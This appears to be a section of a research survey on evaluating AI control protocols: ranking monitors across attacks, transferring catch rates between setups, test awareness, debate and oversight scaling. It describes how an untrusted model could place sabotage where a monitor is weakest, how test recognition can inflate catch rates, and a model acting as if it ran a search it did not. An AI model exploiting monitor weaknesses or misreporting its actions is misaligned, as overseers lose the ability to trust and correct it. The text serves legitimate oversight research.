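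Voting is more appealing for combining scores that have no common unit, such as safety, usefulness and cost, but it can produce a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a published benchmark, with three language models ranked on logic questions by accuracy, by speed and by brevity.

| | First | Second | Third |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
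| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two votes to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues searched for cycles like this and found them in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. Ranking the models by average position avoids cycles, but adding another model can then reverse the order of two others, which happened in 44 subjects.

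Cycles are less common when the scores measure similar things. Across many sets of models, three measures of accuracy always gave a consistent majority order, while a mix of one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures gave one 81% of the time. Safety, usefulness and cost are probably closer to the mix.

With an odd number of criteria, majority voting can't produce a cycle if the protocols can be placed along a line so that each criterion ranks them lower the further they are from the one it ranks first. Protocols that differ only in strictness may well meet this condition, but there is no reason to expect P, Q and R to, because they check for different things. Even an order without cycles may be a bad one, because a protocol that is worse on safety still ranks above another if it is better on usefulness and cost.

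### Rankings that change with the context

A single ranking also hides differences between situations. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the mix of situations can matter. In its example, English speakers prefer model 1 to both of its rivals, and Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, the maximal lottery gives model 1 all the probability. If they cast 45%, model 1 gets only 48%. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a robust lottery, chosen to make the result in the worst group as good as possible. When they divided real votes on chatbots by language, the ordinary lottery chose one model and the robust lottery spread its probability over four.

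In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate lottery for each context. This is difficult because records usually contain only a few comparisons for any one context. Their method, NashEval, first estimates the full table of preferences for a context, correcting for which comparisons the records happen to include. It then trains a model to predict the equilibrium directly from the context.

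They tested it in two settings, one with ten language models and 8,742 prompts, and the other with five driving agents in 256 configurations of a simulated highway. In both, the preferences came from three judges, each with their own consistent ranking. The table gives two measures. Exploitability is how much an opponent could gain against the recommended lottery, so lower is better. Overlap compares the predicted winners with the true ones, and 1 is a perfect match.

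| Method | Language models: exploitability | Language models: overlap | Driving: exploitability | Driving: overlap |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| NashEval | 0.380 | 0.300 | 0.066 | 0.708 |
| NashEval without the correction | 0.398 | 0.287 | 0.068 | 0.713 |
| Bradley–Terry scores for each context, with a correction | 0.395 | 0.274 | 0.099 | 0.525 |
| One maximal lottery for all contexts | 0.423 | 0.246 | 0.105 | 0.505 |

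In the driving test, allowing for cycles made a clear difference, but the correction had almost no effect. The gains on language models were small, and even the best method, with an overlap of 0.3, often picked the wrong winners. The evidence that contexts differ is stronger than the evidence that anyone can predict the winners well. On a set of coding problems, for example, GPT-5 won when Ma and colleagues pooled all the preferences, but it wasn't among the winners for some individual problems.

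For control protocols, a context has to be something the overseer knows before choosing a protocol, such as the audit budget or the type of program. A separate ranking for each budget would be useful, since the order of the protocols in the two invented reports depended on the budget. The overseer doesn't know which attack is coming, so ranking the protocols separately for each attack would not help anyone choose.

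### When to publish a ranking

A ranking is safest when one protocol dominates another, meaning that it does better against every attack and on both usefulness and cost, by more than the sampling error. No choice of weights can then reverse their order. Adding copies of an attack to the table can't reverse it either, though adding a new attack could.

A ranking can also be sound without dominance if it answers a narrower question. For example, if a company has to use one protocol all the time, R ranks above P and Q by guaranteed catch rate. The ranking should be published with that question and the list of attacks, because it would be wrong for a company that has good reason to rule out Attack 3 and can secretly mix P and Q.

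Often only some pairs of protocols have a clear order. Suppose a fourth protocol, S, catches the three attacks 80%, 35% and 25% of the time, at the same cost as the others. P is better than S against all three attacks, but S is better than Q and R against Attack 1 and worse against the other two. These results support only a partial order, with P above S and no other pair ranked. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) recommends reporting partial orders for a similar reason when criteria disagree about which algorithm is better.

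Gordienko and colleagues offer a procedure for the cases in between, provided that a majority vote across scores makes sense. An evaluator checks whether the majority order is consistent and, if so, publishes it. Otherwise, the evaluator looks for a single option that beats all the others or, if there is none, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Of 80 datasets from one collection, 40 supported a full ranking, another 21 had a single winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) design shortlists for users with different preferences, so that no large group would prefer an omitted option to everything on the list. A shortlist of protocols for both hospitals and video game studios might need this property.

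If the ranking of protocols depends on which attacks are in the table or how much each one counts, the research team should publish the table itself as the result, with the number of runs behind each cell. The team should also mark which attacks are variants of one another, since a reader who wants to compute an average can't easily tell this from the catch rates. A table of three protocols and three attacks fits in a few lines of text. With 20 of each, the 400 cells can go in a data file, and the main text can give the value of the game, the equilibrium mix and any pairs in which one protocol dominates the other.

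## Which results carry over from one setup to another

A research team measures catch rates in one setup, but a company that wants to use them will have different programs, different models and a different audit budget. What the company can reuse depends on whether it needs a measured rate, a ranking or a structural result (one that follows from the rules of the game).

| Kind of result | Example | What has to hold in the new setup |
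| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Measured rate | Monitor D catches 82% of flaws | D catches each type of flaw as often as before, and the company knows its own mix of types |
| Ranking | Monitor D catches more flaws than monitor E | Whatever has changed leaves D ahead of E |
| Structural result | More inspections never hurt an inspector who may leave them unused | The rules that the proof relies on |

### Reweighting a catch rate

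In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) developed a theory of transportability, which covers when researchers can apply an experiment's result to a population they haven't experimented on. They complain that most writing on the subject only lists what could go wrong, and that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Their theory works from explicit assumptions that would justify the transfer if true.

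In their first example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If the treatment works equally well at each age in both cities, the researchers can estimate its average effect in New York by weighting the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

The same method works for a monitor. Suppose monitor D finds flaws more easily in short programs than in long ones, and most of the flaws in the experiment were in short programs.

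| | Short programs | Long programs | Overall catch rate |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Monitor D's catch rate | 90% | 50% | |
| Share of flaws in the experiment | 80% | 20% | 82% |
| Share of flaws at the company | 30% | 70% | 62% |

The company should expect 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50% = 62%, even though the experiment reported 82%. In symbols, let x be the protocol, y the event that it catches a flaw and z the length of the program, and let a star mark the company's setup. Then

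P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over all values of z.

The expression do(x) means that somebody set the protocol to x, as an experimenter does, and didn't merely observe who happened to use it.

A selection diagram, as Pearl and Bareinboim call it, shows what this formula assumes. It has three circles labelled "protocol", "program length" and "flaw caught", with arrows from the first two to the third. It also has a square for each way in which the two setups may differ, with an arrow to the circle it affects. If the only square points to "program length", the company can reweight by length. The crucial assumption is that no square points to "flaw caught", which means that D is equally good at catching flaws in programs of the same length in both setups.

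If the company's untrusted model hides flaws better than the one in the experiment, a square has to point to "flaw caught", and reweighting by length isn't enough. A square that points only to "protocol" is harmless, because if the experimenter assigned the protocol, it doesn't matter how often each company chooses D. If squares point to all the circles, the company has no reason to think the two setups have anything in common, so it has to start from scratch.

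Reweighting by the wrong feature can also mislead. Suppose the experimenters recorded which team requested each program but not its length. Their payments team wanted long programs, so D did badly on payments work. At a company whose payments team wants short programs, D's catch rate on that work would be higher than the published rate. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the same measurements can fit two diagrams that require different formulas. More runs of the same experiment therefore can't show which feature matters, so the experimenters need to know something about how the monitor works.

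Unlike the New Yorkers in the medical example, who don't change their age in response to a treatment, an untrusted model that knows it faces monitor D can put all its flaws in long programs. The right weights are then P\*(z | do(x)), the mix of lengths that the red team chooses when it faces this protocol. The company can't observe that mix, because it doesn't see the sabotage it misses. But if the detection rates for each length carry over, D catches at least 50% of flaws, the lowest rate in the table, whatever the mix. The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate, because the company knows how long its ordinary programs are and can reweight the rates for each length in the usual way.

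### How well rates carry over in practice

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, tests how well misbehaviour rates measured before a model's release predict the rates afterwards. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved in each of 20 ways. After the release, they counted again in real use. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, their method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of deliberately difficult prompts.

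For GPT-5.4, the predicted rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories with larger changes. The worst error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2.

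Williams and colleagues then separated two sources of error: changes in users' conversations since the older model's release (the square pointing to "program length") and differences between the test environment and the real one (the square pointing to "flaw caught"). The environment differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Even forecasts based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of only 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. The conversations were mostly ordinary chats, and none of the misbehaviour was planned sabotage, but the results suggest that a control experimenter should make the test environment realistic before refining the mix of tasks.

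### When the model can tell that it is a test

A model may recognise that it is in an experiment rather than in real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the traditional test runs but only 5.4% of real conversations.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six models differed between test questions and ordinary requests, but this difference hardly predicted whether a model's answer showed any awareness of being tested. That awareness is also difficult to measure. A judge model found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of answers when scoring on a four-point scale, but found some sign in more than half of the answers from two of the models when scoring from 0 to 100.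 The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations and during real use, but warns that a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one 2026 study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the report, states that some models can distinguish tests from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment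 because the model so often said it was being tested.

This problem affects some control results more than others. A model instructed by a red team to plant flaws will do so whether or not it recognises a test, so the catch rate for those flaws is fairly safe, unlike an estimate of how often the model would misbehave without instructions. The monitor is usually a language model too, and it might be more suspicious of code that looks like part of a test, which would inflate its catch rate.

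An experimenter could check for this by changing the surroundings while keeping the task the same. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a version of this method, in which researchers recreated each of 50 real coding sessions from the user's first message and compared it with the original. If a monitor catches the same flaw more often in the recreated session than in the real one, its test score is probably too high.

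### When rankings survive

The ranking of monitors can stay the same even when every measured rate changes. If a new untrusted model halves every monitor's catch rate, their order is unchanged. But the ranking can also change when each monitor's rate for each type of program stays the same, because the mix of programs differs. Suppose monitor E catches 70% of flaws in both short and long programs. D catches 82% of flaws in the experiment and 62% at the company, so it ranks above E in the experiment and below E at the company. E overtakes D when more than half of the flaws are in long programs. A monitor is sure to stay ahead under any mix only if it catches a larger share of flaws than its rival in every type of program.

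Kenton and colleagues found rankings of both kinds in 2024. They used nine sets of questions and four judge models, all now old, and had Gemini Pro 1.5 argue in debate and consultancy. In some tasks the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. In others the judge had the same information as the debaters but was usually a weaker model. The table compares the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone.

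| Judge | Judge can't see the article | Judge sees everything | Questions with images |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | no better | worse | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better | not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no clear difference | not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | better | worse | no clear difference |

Debate helped most when the judge lacked facts that a debater could quote, and helped little or not at all when the judge had the facts but lacked ability. Letting the judge read the article worked better than any protocol. An experiment that hides information from a weak overseer may therefore be a poor guide to a setup where the overseer sees everything but understands less of it.

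Debate beat consultancy in all three groups of tasks, but this ranking depended on a rule that made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, consultancy gave higher accuracy than debate on questions about an article. On the other tasks, the two were about equal for the strongest judge, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

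A change of weights can produce this kind of reversal. The AI's own choice was right on 71–88% of questions, depending on the group of tasks. Suppose a judge in consultancy is right 90% of the time when the AI argues for the truth and 20% when it doesn't, while a judge in debate is right 80% and 50% of the time. If the AI is right half the time, the judge is right more often in debate (65%) than in consultancy (55%). If the AI is right 84% of the time, the judge is right more often in consultancy (79%) than in debate (75%). An overseer worried about sabotage should care most about cases where the AI argues for something false, where debate did much better.

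But reweighting the original results would not have predicted the new ones exactly, because judges did worse against a consultant that had chosen a wrong answer than against one that had been assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions an AI gets wrong are harder than average. If so, "the AI argues for the wrong answer" is partly a proxy for the difficulty of the question, which nobody recorded, just as the payments team was a proxy in the earlier example.

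The number of rounds, the order of the answers and choosing the best of four arguments had little effect on accuracy. Tests like these show which differences between two experiments are probably not a reason to ignore one of them.

### From model judges to people

*Confirmation bias* reports two studies with human judges. In the first, 192 people each answered four hard questions with help from a chatbot. The chatbot was right on three of the four. The participants got 71% right, so they would have done better by always trusting it. Half of them had first read arguments for both answers. This didn't help overall, but it did help on the questions the chatbot got wrong, which is similar to what Kenton and colleagues found with model judges. That benefit therefore seems to carry over to people, although the finding comes from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned.

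In the second study, 106 people answered 48 questions each. They saw an AI's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then had about 20 minutes to check it online. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. They may have taken any fact that supported part of the answer as support for all of it. Ten people who never saw the AI's answer got 73% right, about as well as the others did.

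The effect of the list changed during the study. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list were right 72% of the time and those without it 74%, a statistically significant difference. The researchers then revised the instructions and began paying $15 for most correct answers. Among the remaining 39 participants, the figures were 75% and 74%, which was not a significant difference. The new pay and instructions may have removed the harm, or the second group may have been too small to show it. The tasks and the AI's answers stayed the same, so reports of AI control experiments with human auditors should include the auditors' pay and instructions.

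The researchers also reanalysed a more optimistic experiment that Bowman and colleagues published in 2022, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On factual questions, the longer people talked to the model, the less likely they were to be right. They may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. If so, their advantage came from knowing things the model didn't, and it would shrink as models learn more.

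### One formula for four games

If a single formula described how oversight changes with the models' abilities, researchers could use results from today's models to predict oversight of stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) looked for such a formula. They had many models play each other in four games, each with an overseer and an evader, and gave every model an Elo rating for each role. They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on a public chatbot leaderboard.

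The formula has three parts. A model too weak to play at all gains nothing from small improvements. Above some threshold, its rating in the game rises linearly with its general rating. Once it plays perfectly, further improvement makes no difference. The results of a simple counting game roughly followed this shape. Straight lines were a reasonable approximation in the four oversight games, but their slopes were very different.

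| Game | As models become more capable | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
| :--- | :--- | :---: |
| Mafia: villagers look for a secret killer | Both roles improve, the overseer faster | 13.5% |
| Debate: a judge chooses between two sides | Only the overseer improves | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code: a reviewer looks for a hidden flaw | Both roles improve, the evader faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames: a monitor tries to prevent a simulated escape | Only the overseer improves | 9.4% |

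The 400-point gap is in general rating, and the percentages are extrapolated from the fitted lines, not measured. They are calculated for a chain of oversight in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 80% of the time succeed together 64% of the time. Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that gave the highest overall success rate, and assumed that no model reaches the point where improvement stops helping.

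Debate's raw score of 51.7% is far above those of the other three games, but a judge who guesses at random would score 50%, while random play almost never wins the other games. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect play scores 100%, debate's score is (51.7 − 50) / 50, or about 3%, which would put it last. The games involve different tasks, so neither ranking is a good reason to prefer one kind of oversight.

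The slopes may not carry over even to another version of the same game. In debate, the judge improved on three of four sets of questions, but on the fourth neither side changed much. *Confirmation bias* points out that the questions didn't get harder as the judges got better, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. In the code game, more capable evaders were better at writing flaws that worked, but their working flaws were no harder to spot. If every attacker in another setup could write a working flaw, greater ability might no longer give them an advantage.

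The experiment also used only one version of most of the games, and the evaders were models instructed to deceive. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the steps in a real chain may affect one another. Their formula is useful for organising results from many models, but an overseer would need to measure the slopes again for its own tasks.

### Results that follow from the rules

Extra inspections, like any extra moves, never hurt an inspector who may leave them unused. The proof doesn't use catch rates, so the result holds for any monitor, model or set of programs.

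The finding that an extra inspection helps carries over from one setup to another, but the size of the improvement has to be recalculated. In Dresher's game with ten parts, a third audit improves the company's result by 0.10 if there is no penalty for a caught flaw, and by about 0.17 if the penalty equals the gain from an uncaught one.

A small change in the rules can also remove the guarantee. An extra audit can do more harm than good if the company has to use every audit it pays for and each one delays the release, or if the extra audit reveals something useful to the untrusted model. In a game that isn't zero-sum, the other side may respond to the inspector's new option in a way that leaves both worse off. To reuse a structural result, a research team therefore has to compare the two sets of rules closely, but it doesn't have to compare the tasks.

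In practice, players may use an extra option badly. Gemini Pro 1.5 could have ignored the debate and answered on its own, yet on some tasks it did worse with a debate than without one. The first participants in the human study could also have ignored their list of questions. If a protocol does worse with a larger audit budget, the research team should first suspect that the protocol uses its audits badly or that the sample is too small.

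### What an experiment has to report

Readers need to know how an experiment worked before they can decide which of its results to reuse. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on AI systems that predict how an environment will change, recommends that comparable safety studies declare, among other things, what the system is protecting, what counts as a hazard, how long the test lasts, who may intervene and which version of the model the researchers used. It also recommends reporting safety and capability together.

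Control experiments need a longer list because they have an opponent and a limited audit budget.

| What to report | What a reader can do with it |
| :--- | :--- |
| Each side's moves and information, who commits first, when play ends and which harm is reversible | Check whether a structural result applies |
| Versions, settings and instructions of all models, and the pay and instructions of human auditors | Judge whether the catch rates for each type of flaw still hold |
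| How the researchers chose the tasks, and any features that make flaws harder to find | Reweight the false alarms and find the worst type of task |
| Every attack, with variants marked, and the red team's time, tries, computing power and knowledge of the protocol | Judge how thorough the search for a worst case was |
| The audit budget, the number of audits used and the time each one took | Recalculate the results for a different budget |
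| The definitions of "harmful" and "caught", and how often the judge was wrong | Correct the rates or apply another definition |
| Counts of catches, misses and false alarms for each protocol, attack and task, including flaws that several checks missed together | Apply other weights and compare combinations of checks |
| The amount of useful work finished, and the total cost | Rule out protocols that are safe only because they stop the work |
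| Results for guessing, for trusting the model and for random audits with the same budget | See how much the protocol adds |
| Signs that models recognised the test, compared with the same signs in ordinary use | Judge how realistic the experiment was |
| The differences between setups that the researchers expect to matter, and those they have tested | Draw a selection diagram for the new setup |
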